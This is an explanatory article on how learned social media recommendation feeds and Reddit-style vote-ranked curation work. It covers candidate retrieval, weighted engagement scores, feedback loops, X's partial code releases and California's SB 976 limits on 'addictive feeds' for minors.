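# Black-box recommendation algorithms and the effort to regulate them for minors

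## How does a social media feed decide what to show?

A feed is the series of posts that a social media platform shows a user. The simplest kind is chronological, with the newest posts first, usually from accounts the user follows. The main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) instead use software that selects posts from an enormous pool, many from accounts the user doesn't follow, and orders them separately for each person. Engineers call this software a recommendation algorithm or recommender system. A feed is personalised if its content or order depends on data about the viewer.

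The system ranks posts using pieces of data called signals, such as a like, a comment, a pause over a photo, or the share of a video that someone watched before swiping on. Engagement is the general term for user activity of this kind that a platform can measure. On the large platforms the ranking is mostly learned, meaning that it comes from the predictions of a program called a model. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the model's internal numbers by fitting them to records of what users did in the past. The records contain many people whose history resembles Anna's and who watch football clips to the end, so a model that fits those records well will give football clips a high score when Anna opens the app, even though nobody wrote a rule that she should see football.

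Legislators turned to ranking, particularly for minors (people under 18), because they saw a risk in the design of the services as well as in individual posts. In its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the California legislature's 2024 findings: about 95 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds use at least one social media platform, more than a third report using social media "constantly", and the US Surgeon General had warned of poorer sleep, depression and self-harm. The resulting act, Senate Bill 976, restricts the use of personal data to choose posts but does not tell platforms which posts to carry. Without a parent's consent, a platform may not show an "addictive feed" to a user it knows is a minor. The phrase is a legal term for most personalised feeds of user-made posts and does not mean that anyone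 has shown them to be addictive.

The act also led to some of the best public descriptions of how these feeds work. Meta (which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads), TikTok and Google's YouTube all sued to block it, and their engineers and expert witnesses explained the systems in written testimony, called declarations. X published large parts of its code in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and engineers at other companies, several of them Chinese, write papers about the systems they run. The declarations come from companies trying to win lawsuits, and X's code describes only X. But the accounts give the main steps in the same order, so the outline is fairly reliable even where the details are secret.

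### Removing posts and gathering candidates

Platforms first use software and staff to remove posts that break their written rules, and this step does not depend on who is viewing the feed. Meta's expert told the US District Court that the company begins with a rules-based filter for "problematic items", such as sexual images. YouTube recommends only videos that it has not removed under its Community Guidelines, and TikTok keeps videos that violate its guidelines out of the pool for its main feed, "For You". The court treated these rules as a filter applied before the personalised part of the system. Citing California's brief, it also noted that a recommender may still promote material that the platform's own standards condemn, such as posts that encourage self-harm.

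X filters posts both before and after ranking them. According to the notes to its published code (X, 2026), the first round drops duplicates, old posts, the viewer's own posts, posts the viewer has already seen, and anything from accounts or with keywords the viewer has blocked or muted. The second round removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the same kind of filtering through the company's 2025 release, roughly 615,000 lines of code. That release dropped posts more than 48 hours old, and four of the filters applied after ranking used labels from Grok, X's own language model, if the company had switched those filters on.

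The remaining items are still far too many to rank carefully. YouTube says it hosts 20 billion videos. *E2E-GRec* (2025), an engineering paper on recommenders, describes the usual solution, in which a fast, rough method cuts billions of items to a small set of candidates and a slower, better model then works only on those. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's system gathers about 1,700 candidates when someone opens the For You timeline. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from strangers through about 35 separate sources that the code merges.

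Those sources may have little to do with the individual user. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) simulates a video app based on what it presents as the standard industrial design. The app draws about 100 candidate videos from three sources: new videos by creators the user follows, the top 1 percent of all videos by speed of spread, and videos whose content is close to the user's interests. A user might therefore see a dieting video because someone they follow made it, because it is spreading quickly, or because their own history suggests an interest in dieting. A post that no source retrieves cannot appear, even if it would have scored well.

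### How embeddings find similar posts and people

To find posts by strangers that a user might respond to, the system needs a quick way to measure how well a post matches a user. Most platforms use embeddings for this. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or a post, much as a pair of coordinates represents a place on a map. Training adjusts the numbers so that users and posts that match well end up close to each other. In the small model that X released in May 2026 for outsiders to run, each embedding has 256 numbers.

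X uses a two-tower model. One neural network (the "user tower") turns a person's features and history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, and a second network turns each post into a list of the same length. The system compares a user with a post by multiplying their lists position by position and adding up the results, which gives the dot product. For example, suppose a user has the list (0.9, 0.1), one post has (0.8, 0.2) and another has (0.1, 0.9). The first post scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the first goes into the pool of candidates ahead of the second.

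The positions come from training, and no engineer decides what they mean. Training adjusts the numbers to give a larger product for pairs in which the user responded and a smaller one for other pairs. If the same people keep watching the same dieting videos, those videos move closer together on the map, even if nobody has labelled them. An older method, still in X's 2025 code, similarly sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the release does not disclose what each community represents.

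The method is fast because the system can compute the posts' lists before anybody opens the app, and then only has to look up which ones are near the user's list. Even that lookup is usually approximate. *Retrieval-as-a-Service* (2026), an analysis of industrial systems of this kind, describes each stage as a trade-off between efficiency and the richness of the match. The method also loses some accuracy. *OneMall* (2026), on the shopping service of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, explains that its retrieval model handles user and item separately and so cannot use facts about the pair, such as the user having recently clicked on several items with the same tag. The ranking model can use such facts, which makes its predictions much better.

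Embeddings also let a platform learn about one person from the behaviour of others. YouTube's vice president of engineering told the court that its recommender "considers billions of signals", including what "similarly situated users" enjoyed. In the declaration's example, someone who watches videos about self-driving cars may be shown others that people with similar interests liked. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research group that filed a brief on California's side, describes the same process as building and comparing behavioural profiles. A teenager who has watched only a few videos can already get recommendations based mostly on what other people did.

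### Predicting each response

The ranking model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways. Meta's expert gave p(like), p(comment) and p(video completion) as examples of the company's predictions, where p is the probability of the event in brackets. A p(like) of 0.30 is a prediction of about 30 likes for every 100 times the feed shows a similar post to a similar user. The expert said such models are similar to those "used in recommender systems across the industry".

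Not all of the predictions are about clicks. In another declaration, which EPIC quotes, Meta gave as further examples the likelihood that the user will find a post worth their time, that they will click on the author's profile, and that their response will encourage others to share more in future. X publishes a list of fifteen predictions. Eleven are of actions X wants more of, such as a like, a reply, a repost, a click on the author's profile, or "dwell", which means staying on the post. The other four are that the user will mark the post as not interesting, mute the author, block the author, or report the post.

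The inputs to ranking models have changed quickly. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) says the ranking model that Twitter released in 2023 used several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and their past interactions, many of them designed by engineers. X's 2026 notes report that the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". Its new model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and works from the sequence of the user's past actions. LinkedIn appears to have moved in the same direction. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequential recommender, which treats a person's behaviour as an ordered series, somewhat as a language model treats words.

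The predictions improve through constant correction. *OneMall* describes a pipeline that creates a training example each time an item is shown to a user, storing what the system knew about the user and the item and what the user then did. If the model predicted a 0.70 chance of a click and the user did not click, it adjusts its internal numbers slightly so that it would predict a lower chance next time. With enough examples the probabilities can become quite accurate, but they only predict what people will do, not what people would choose on reflection or what is good for them.

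### One score from many predictions

A list of fifteen probabilities does not yet put posts in order. One post may be likelier to get a like and another likelier to hold the viewer to the end. To rank them the platform needs a single number for each, and it gets that number from a value function, a formula that gives each kind of response a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

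For three responses, the formula is score = w₁ × p(like) + w₂ × p(comment) + w₃ × p(completion). Li and Gao distinguish predicting how users will react, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth. Better data can correct a bad forecast, but it can't settle whether a comment should count for five likes or fifteen.

Much can depend on that judgment. In an invented example, a 15-year-old opens an app, and the top place could go to either a friend's photo or a stranger's dieting video. She is more likely to like or comment on the photo, but much more likely to watch the video to the end than to look at the photo for the set time that counts as "completion."

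| | Friend's photo | Dieting video |
|---|---|---|
| p(like) | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| p(comment) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| p(completion) | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Score with weights 1, 5, 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Score with weights 1, 15, 1 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

With weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a comment and 1 for completion, the photo scores 0.30 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.75 and the video scores 0.08 + 5 × 0.02 + 0.70 = 0.88, so the video ranks first. If the weight of a comment rises to 15 while the girl, the posts and the predictions stay the same, the photo ranks first, by 1.25 to 1.08. The two tie at a comment weight of about 9.3.

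The score has no term for dieting. The video goes first because of its high p(completion), and a video about volcanoes with the same three probabilities would get the same place. A TikTok employee quoted by EPIC said that the algorithm "doesn't care about the content". The subject of a post can still greatly affect the predictions, because the model may have learned from the girl's history that she watches dieting videos to the end. But the formula doesn't account for whether the subject is good or bad for her. In X's 2025 code, Grok's labels did sort posts into 32 topics, but Bekavac and Mayer found that the code used those topics only for metrics and logging.

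Weights can also be negative. X gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, so posts that seem likely to provoke them rank lower. Suppose the invented app also predicts a tap on "not interested", with a weight of −10, and estimates its probability at 0.03 for the video and 0.005 for the photo. Under the first set of weights, the video's score then drops from 0.88 to 0.58 and the photo's from 0.75 to 0.70, so the photo ranks above the video. A platform can therefore choose weights that let a small probability of a negative response outweigh a large probability of a mildly positive one.

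### What real weights look like

X offers the clearest view of weights in actual use. In the version that Twitter published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply was worth 27 expected likes. Bekavac and Mayer found that all 30 weights in the 2025 release were set to 0.0 in the public code, with the working values kept elsewhere. The code therefore showed which responses the system predicted, but not which ones raised a post's score. On 13 August 2026, X published a set of working weights. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, for the Russian site SecurityLab, that copying a post's link counts for 40 times as much as a like under these weights.

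Li and Gao note that the weight of a reply also fell from 13.5 to 5.0 in the August figures. In the invented example above, the same change to the comment weight would move the dieting video ahead of the friend's photo and into the top place. X's other weights differ from the invented ones, so the example doesn't predict what would happen on X, but it illustrates what a single edit to a configuration file can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis of the 2023 release, observed that platforms adjust their weights frequently and that Twitter had already updated its published file once.

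Because the formula is a weighted sum, a higher probability of one response can make up for a lower probability of another. With the 2023 weights, a rise of 0.27 in the probability of a like cancelled a fall of 0.01 in the probability of a reply. Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility and argue that it favours posts that draw quick reactions. They compared tweets about the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up an average of 33.0 percent of the engagement on tweets that linked to low-credibility sources and 46.4 percent on tweets that linked to high-credibility sources. The formula has no term for credibility, but it can still treat the two groups differently because people respond to them differently. In Li and Gao's simulation of the 2023 system, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the two groups and sometimes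 widened it.

What the weights are for is a matter of dispute. YouTube told the court that it optimises its recommender "for long-term user satisfaction", and TikTok that its system looks for the videos a person would find most interesting and informative. EPIC argues that the real aim is behaviour that brings in advertising revenue, and that for many companies this means engagement. Both could be partly right, since people do tend to spend time on what they enjoy. The actual weights would tell an outsider more than either description, and most platforms treat theirs as confidential. (Whether a feed for young users could pursue some other goal is a separate question, for later.)

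### The final order

The platform adjusts the ranking produced by these scores before the user sees it. *E2E-GRec* calls this stage re-ranking and lists its usual purposes as diversity, fairness and monetisation. Part of the reason for it is technical. X's ranking model scores each candidate post independently of the others, which keeps the scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse. But this means the scores don't reflect whether the five best posts are nearly the same, so if the platform wants variety, it has to add it afterwards.

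X does this with a series of multipliers. One lowers the score of a post if its author already has another post higher up. Others apply to whole classes of post. By default, the 2025 code multiplied a post's score by 0.75 if it came from outside the user's network and by 0.75 again if it was a reply, so a reply from outside the network kept about 56 percent of its original score. The system then sorts the posts, takes the top of the list, and adds advertisements, suggested accounts and about twenty other kinds of material, some of them at fixed positions. The May 2026 code includes a component that tracks sensitive posts so that advertisements do not appear near them.

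A rule that limits repeated authors doesn't limit repeated subjects. If one creator made the three best-scoring dieting videos, X's multiplier would lower the scores of the second and third, but it would leave all three unchanged if they came from different creators. A platform can write a rule that limits runs of posts on one theme, but it must first decide which themes to count and find a way to recognise them.

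Most feeds still follow the sequence of removal, candidates, predictions, score and reordering, but some companies are now merging steps. Liu and Chen (2026), in *UNIQUE*, describe a system at Baidu, the Chinese search company, that gathers and ranks candidates in one model, because using a separate model for each step loses information. Baidu uses it for its homepage feed and short videos. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a statement quoted by Bekavac and Mayer that the company is "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system that runs chatbots.

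### The feedback loop

A user's response to one feed affects the next. On each request, X fetches the user's recent engagement history and gives it to the model, so a video that someone has just liked can change what appears when they refresh the screen, without any retraining. Retraining is a slower process that uses the responses of all users to adjust the model's internal numbers, which changes its predictions for everyone.

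The model chooses what people see and is then trained on how they respond, which creates a feedback loop. If the 15-year-old in the example watches the dieting video to the end, her embedding moves closer to similar videos, more of them enter her candidate pool, and their p(completion) rises. Her friend's photo was further down the feed, and she closed the app before reaching it, so the system has no record that she would have commented on it. A recommender gets direct evidence only about the posts it has shown, so an early guess that was wrong, or right for only one evening, can go uncorrected for a long time.

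The loop is more worrying because engagement is an imperfect measure of what people want. Someone may watch a video to the end out of delight, anxiety or disbelief, and the predicted chance of completion goes up in each case. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's algorithm detects what users hate and shows them more of it. Ziv Epstein of Stanford University, who co-wrote the paper, attributed the result to X optimising its feed for engagement. The effect was stronger for self-described Democrats, and the researchers could not determine why. The study covers only one platform, and its numbers cannot safely be applied to teenagers and dieting. But the same mechanism could operate on any feed whose score counts an angry response the same as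 a pleased one.

*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* simulates an app that first shows each new video to a random audience, for about 200 to 500 views. If engagement exceeds 15 percent of views, the video enters the general pool. If it then draws more than 100 interactions an hour, it joins the "viral" pool, from which the system serves everyone. Real platforms will have different thresholds, but the design shows how the reactions of a few hundred randomly chosen people can decide whether a video reaches millions.

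Users can, in principle, counteract the loop. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested in this tweet", and thought that users could improve their feeds by spending some time on such taps. It is doubtful how well this works on other platforms. A 2025 report on Instagram's accounts for teenagers by Arturo Béjar and others, cited by EPIC, found that the "not interested" button did not significantly change the type of content Instagram recommended.

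## How does rule-based community curation work?

In rule-based community curation, people write rules for what belongs in a community, volunteers remove what doesn't, members vote on the rest, and a fixed formula turns the votes into a ranked list that is the same for everyone. The best-known example is Reddit, founded in 2005, which consists of many communities called subreddits, each with its own subject, such as r/Android for users of Android phones. Reddit has since moved much of its ranking to machine learning, but its older formula is still the clearest example of a feed that an outsider could check with a calculator.

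### Rules and volunteer moderators

Reddit's Content Policy applies to the whole site, and subreddits each have further rules "tailored to their unique purposes and needs", according to the company's filing with California's attorney general (Reddit, 2023). The moderators who write and enforce a subreddit's rules are unpaid users who founded the community or joined its team later. They can remove posts and ban people from the subreddit.

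A community's rules can be much narrower than a company's. Suppose a subreddit for school runners has had trouble with extreme dieting. Its moderators can add the rule "No posts about cutting calories" and remove any post that breaks it. They don't need to estimate how anyone will respond to such posts, and a 15-year-old can read the rule before posting.

Software does some of the enforcement. Automod, Reddit's long-standing tool, usually looks for particular words, phrases or patterns (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). A moderator could set it to hold every post that contains "calorie deficit" until a person has looked at it. This filter will catch posts that warn against dieting as well as posts that promote it, but a moderator can find the line of the filter that caused the mistake and change it.

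Wikipedia also relies on written rules and volunteers, but it has no feed to rank. Its editors work on a shared article, argue about it on a public discussion page, and settle most disputes by consensus rather than by vote. Anyone can see who changed what in an article's history. Reddit's members mostly don't edit each other's work, so they need another way to decide which of several hundred posts belongs at the top of the page.

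### The "hot" formula

Members of a subreddit can vote a post up or down. Reddit's "hot" ranking, which the company once published as part of its source code, combined the result with the time of posting. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the formula was:

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (posting time in seconds ÷ 45,000)

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give it, so it is 1 for 10, 2 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in net votes therefore adds one point to the score. Posting 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later also adds one point, so a post with 100 net votes ties with one that has 10 and went up 12.5 hours later.

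Reddit counted seconds from a set time on 8 December 2005. Moving the starting point changes every score by the same amount and doesn't affect their order, so the hypothetical example below counts from 8:00 a.m. on Monday.

| Post | Net votes | Posted | Vote term | Time term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | Sunday, 19:30 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 100 | Monday, 8:00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
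| C | 10 | Monday, 20:30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| D | 50 | Monday, 14:00 | 1.70 | 0.48 | 2.18 |

Post D ranks first, although A has twenty times as many votes. The other three posts tie. If a post had more downvotes than upvotes, the formula subtracted the logarithm instead of adding it, so a post at −10 lost a point.

This calculation doesn't use the current time. Miller (2015) explains in *Deriving the Reddit Formula* that new posts start with higher scores instead of old posts losing points as they age, so the order of two posts can change only if somebody votes. Miller also derived a very similar formula from a simple model in which readers reload the page at random and benefit only from stories they haven't seen. On those assumptions, the 45,000 suits someone who visits every 5.43 hours.

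The derivation also exposed a weakness in Reddit's formula, which used the difference between upvotes and downvotes and ignored the proportion. A post with 100 upvotes and no downvotes got the same vote term as a post with 600 upvotes and 500 downvotes, although almost half the voters disliked the second. Miller proposed a version that used the share of upvotes, under which the second post would need to be about 3.2 hours newer to rank equally with the first. Miller was hesitant about the change because the model treats every liked story as equally valuable and would push exceptional ones down the ranking too quickly.

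Publishing the code allowed an outsider to make this argument and others to reuse the formula. Blender, the open-source 3D graphics project, has a copy of Reddit's formula with an added penalty for unpopular posts. Once downvotes exceed upvotes by a set margin, each downvote lowers a post's score by six points, the equivalent of 75 hours of age. The penalty seems drastic, but anyone can read the code and object.

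Hacker News, a technology forum run by the investment firm Y Combinator, took a different approach to time. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) examined the forum's released code and found that age counted for more than votes. The main part of the formula was:

score = (points − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

Scores here fall as posts age, and extra votes don't offset a fixed number of hours. A one-hour-old story with 11 points ties with a 101-point story that is about 6.3 hours old. When the first story is ten hours old, the second would have to be about 31 hours old to tie. The code also allowed for extra penalties, so votes and ages alone might not reproduce the front page exactly.

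None of these formulas has a term for the viewer. On Reddit, everyone who opened a subreddit and chose "hot" got the same order. The home page did differ between users, because it drew on the subreddits each person had joined. According to *What Is Reddit?*, an older guide to the site, a user who left every subreddit would have seen an empty page. Reddit also adjusted the scores there. mitodl's *Sorting*, developer notes for a site modelled on Reddit, describes a "normalized" version of the hot formula that kept busy communities from crowding out quiet ones. (Whether the law should count a feed like this as personalised is a question for the section on American states.)

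### How Reddit ranks posts now

Reddit stopped publishing its main source code in 2017, so outsiders can't confirm which parts of the old formula still run, though the home feed has clearly changed. The "Best" sort for that feed originally used votes, the age of posts and how long a person had spent in a community. Reddit then announced, according to Social Media Today, that on mobile phones it would instead use machine learning to predict what each user would enjoy, based on their votes, subscriptions, posts and comments. Adweek reported that Reddit later made Best the default on the home feed and removed the controls for choosing a different sort. The company had found that more than 99 percent of users chose only Best or New there. By then, few people seem to have been using the hot formula on their home page, even though it was easy to check.

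Reddit has also reduced the role of its shared front page. According to heise online's *More personalization*, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that new users would no longer see r/popular, a list of leading posts from across the site. He said that "r/popular sucks" and that it gave a false impression of one culture across the whole site. Even r/popular's ranking was no longer easy to recompute. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of that feed, could describe its score only as "likely" based on recency, upvotes and the rate of comments, with some further measures of quality.

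In October 2026 Reddit announced that it was splitting the home feed into two tabs. "For You" mixes posts from the user's own communities with recommendations from others, and "Following" leaves the recommendations out. Someone who reads r/GooglePixel might see posts from r/Samsung in For You without having joined it (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book*). The app opens on whichever tab the person used last. However, For You comes first on the screen (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit introduces For You feed*). Reddit said the change would reach users worldwide within a few weeks.

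Personalisation may soon cover more of Reddit's audience. Rijo reports in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years* (2026) that 77.7 million of the site's 130.3 million daily visitors were logged out in the second quarter of 2026, and that Reddit plans to make logging in the norm. A login gives the company a history it can use to make predictions. The advertising motive EPIC described applies here too, as Moehring noted in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (2023), a study of Reddit's news feed.

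### What an outsider can check

Under Reddit's hot formula, a suspicious member could recompute the order of a page from the posts' votes and posting times. The result was approximate because Reddit blurred the displayed vote counts to confuse spammers, but a post far from its expected place would stand out, and the member could ask whether someone had intervened.

Users can challenge a removal by checking it against the rule the moderator cites. If a moderator of a running subreddit deletes a girl's post and cites the rule on calories, she can read the rule and argue that her post, about eating enough before a race, didn't break it. The subreddit normally lists its moderators' usernames, so she can send them her argument. They don't have to agree, but if they refuse, she can join another running community or start one, and other members who share her complaint can follow.

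She can even leave Reddit for Lemmy, an open-source alternative where people run their own communities. Lemmy publishes its ranking formula and explains each part. Lemmy (2019) also compares the formula with those of its rivals, and prefers Hacker News's treatment of time to Reddit's. But she would leave behind the other members and years of old discussions, and a smaller site may have nobody to talk to about cross-country running.

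Reddit's Rules Hub, a moderation tool, uses large language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rule. Horne reports that moderators still write the rules, choose whether the system flags or removes posts, and can test a rule on old posts first. They can also read logs of why the system acted. Judging intent should help with posts that warn against dieting, which a keyword filter would wrongly catch. But nobody can read a language model's judgments in advance, as they can a list of banned words. By August 2026, moderators from more than 700 communities had tested the tool, and Reddit said it wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

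Researchers also have trouble getting the data, and a ranking formula is of little use to an auditor who can't collect the votes. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an assessment by a Brazilian research group, rated the transparency of the site's user posts as "Negligible". The group tested Reddit's API, the channel through which outside programs request data, and found that the same search returned different numbers of posts depending on how it was sorted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* that public API access will end in March 2027, and that Reddit is also ending RSS, a standard format for following new posts from outside the site. Reddit says that AI companies and other automated users were abusing both.

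### Herding and vote manipulation

Voters can usually see how others have voted and may follow them, so a vote count may not pool many independent opinions as intended. Popular comments attracting more upvotes wouldn't prove this, because good comments would attract them anyway.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a randomised experiment on an unnamed social news site. They randomly gave some new comments a single upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone for comparison. The upvote made people 32 percent more likely to rate the comment positively and raised its final score by 25 percent on average. The downvote had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people added their own negative ratings while others corrected the downvote, and these reactions cancelled out.

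The experiment also tested whether upvotes merely attracted friendlier voters. Taylor reports little evidence of that. The same groups of people gave a larger share of upvotes after seeing an upvote, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. The size of the effect also varied with the comment's topic.

A 25 percent bonus would add only about 0.1 to a post's score under Reddit's hot formula, the equivalent of being about 73 minutes newer. The logarithm dampens herding among posts that already have many votes. The danger is greater where an item's position affects whether people see it and vote on it. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) describes how this happens with comments. Reddit's "best" sort ranks comments by a cautious estimate of their share of upvotes, which is deliberately low when there are few votes. A comment that 85 percent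 of voters like needs about 25 votes before its score reflects that. Early comments get those votes while the discussion is busy, and later ones start near the bottom, where few people see them. This feedback loop is much like the one in a learned feed, but a reader can find its cause in a few lines of code.

The same logarithm makes it easier to manipulate a post's ranking early on. A post gains one point by rising from 1 net vote to 10, which takes nine extra votes, and the same one point by rising from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes 9,000. Someone with nine spare accounts could therefore give a new post a boost equivalent to 12.5 hours of recency, and genuine voters might then follow the false ones. Reddit forbids this, but cheats can learn exactly what to aim for from a published formula, which is a fair argument for keeping some details secret.

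Reddit's newer defences target accounts and posts without changing the vote formula. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, lists a September change that keeps posts out of recommendations if their author has ignored a request to prove they are human or to register their automation. In October, Reddit began testing a 12-hour pause for people who submit nearly the same post to many communities.

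### Unexplained removals and harmful communities

The girl in the runners' subreddit could argue her case because the moderator cited a rule, but many moderators don't. In October 2026 Reddit was still only testing automatic notices to tell authors that a moderator had removed their post without adding a reason. The notices didn't include a reason either, and the test excluded comments and anything that Automod removed. Someone whose post is removed without a reason may know less about why than the written rules would suggest.

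Moderators also differ greatly in how they apply their rules. *What Is Reddit?* notes that some subreddits enforce very strict policies, with removals and bans, and others do not. Most of these volunteers are untrained and unpaid, and users usually can't vote them out. A few people can end up moderating many large communities. When Huffman announced the retreat from r/popular, he also said Reddit would limit how many heavily visited subreddits one person may moderate.

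A community can follow its own rules and still do harm. Votes measure what members approve of, and moderators enforce what the community's founders wanted. r/fatpeoplehate, a subreddit devoted to mocking fat people, had a written rule against expressing sympathy for them. Its members voted and its moderators removed dissent, as community curation intends. Reddit closed it in June 2015 for harassment under its sitewide policy. The freedom to leave doesn't solve this problem, because when members who object leave, the remaining group is more extreme.

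A minor's experience therefore depends heavily on which communities they join and who runs them. The hot formula did not use age, so a 13-year-old and a 40-year-old in the same subreddit saw the same list. Reddit keeps some communities labelled "not safe for work" out of r/popular, but the label protects a child only from the material it covers, and a forum that encourages extreme dieting might not carry it. Neither the vote experiment nor the r/popular audit was a study of minors, so they can't show whether a teenager fares better with a vote-sorted list than with a learned one.

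## Why is a learned feed harder to understand and govern?

A Reddit user could check the site's old "hot" formula with a calculator, but nobody outside a company can do the same with a learned feed. In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell (2016) gives three reasons why people struggle to understand systems that classify and rank, from spam filters to credit scoring. A company or government may keep the workings secret. Most people lack the technical skill to read them. Machine learning is also opaque in itself, because of how the algorithms work and the scale they need to be useful.

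Disclosure fully removes only the secrecy. If a platform publishes the weight it gives to a comment, anyone can read the number and a regulator can object to it. Overcoming the shortage of skill requires trained people with time to spare, and few of them have worked on code of this kind. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies that audited algorithms, only one of which inspected source code directly, and that study looked at mobile news apps. This obstacle may be shrinking, since Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and follow references through X's code, and verified the results themselves.

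Machine learning would make a feed hard to understand even if every file were public and every reader an expert. A moderator can rewrite or delete a written rule such as "No posts about cutting calories." But a model's tendency to show dieting videos to a 15-year-old comes from a great many internal numbers acting together, and the same numbers also help it rank football clips, so there is no single line to delete. Publishing the trained model would be valuable because outsiders could run it and record its output, but they would still have to infer its behavior from these tests because they couldn't read it from the numbers.

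### What X published and what it left out

X is the only major social network to have published code from its recommender, so it is the best available test of what disclosure can achieve. It first released code on 31 March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

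*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that Twitter released the code, but that key parameters, lists of features, the trained model's internal numbers and the data were missing or only sketched. Critics quoted by Fortune called the release "completely dishonest" for this reason (Robison, 2023, *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation*). That seems too harsh, because outsiders did learn things that no other platform had disclosed. A reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author then engaged with it. Twitter also multiplied the scores of users who paid for a blue checkmark, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who didn't.

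The 2025 update added about 65,000 lines of code but gave outsiders less information in some places. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through the code until they found its source or could trace it no further. They sorted the components into four classes. In the most open class, the code contains both the logic and the values, as with the rule that drops posts after 48 hours. In the next, the logic is public but X sets the values elsewhere, as it did with the ranking weights. The third class covers components that the code calls but doesn't contain, such as the ranking model, and the fourth covers those that appear only as a name. They counted 13 dead ends, where code that runs depends on something X left out.

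They also found that X's release included old code that the 2025 For You feed no longer used, such as settings for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A critic who didn't check whether the code was still in use could have accused X of something it had stopped doing.

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system and described its model code as "example code" (X, 2026). It withheld the weights "for security reasons" and included neither the training data nor a trained model, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms, told Engadget that the release lacked the model needed to run the algorithm. Users posted long threads about how to go viral under the new code, and one drew more than 350,000 views. John Thickstun, a computer scientist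 at Cornell, said nobody could draw such conclusions from the release.

X's next releases addressed part of this criticism. In May it added the small trained model for outsiders to run, and on 13 August it published working weights, filters and the model's configuration. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, reported that this made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger. Antipov reported that readers could now see, for example, that X gives new authors a bonus. The Knight First Amendment Institute had warned in 2023 that people could use published code to game a feed, which is a real drawback. But X withheld its weights in January for security reasons and published them seven months later, so other platforms' decision to keep theirs secret looks at least partly like a choice.

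Two gaps are harder to close. TechCrunch's account doesn't mention the records of user behaviour that the model learns from, and X could hardly publish those without exposing people's private histories. Outsiders also can't confirm that the public code is the code X runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to compare it with the live system. Hutchinson's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) notes that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

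### When a rule becomes an input

The paid checkmark shows how much less the code can reveal once a model takes over a decision. In 2023, Twitter's code boosted posts from accounts with the checkmark using two multipliers written in a file. According to NYU CSMaP, the first change a member of the public proposed to the code was to reduce them. Jonathan Stray, a researcher on recommender systems, noted that if the boost counted as paid promotion, the US Federal Trade Commission might require Twitter to label the posts as advertisements. A regulator that wanted to end the boost could have ordered Twitter to remove the multipliers and then checked the file.

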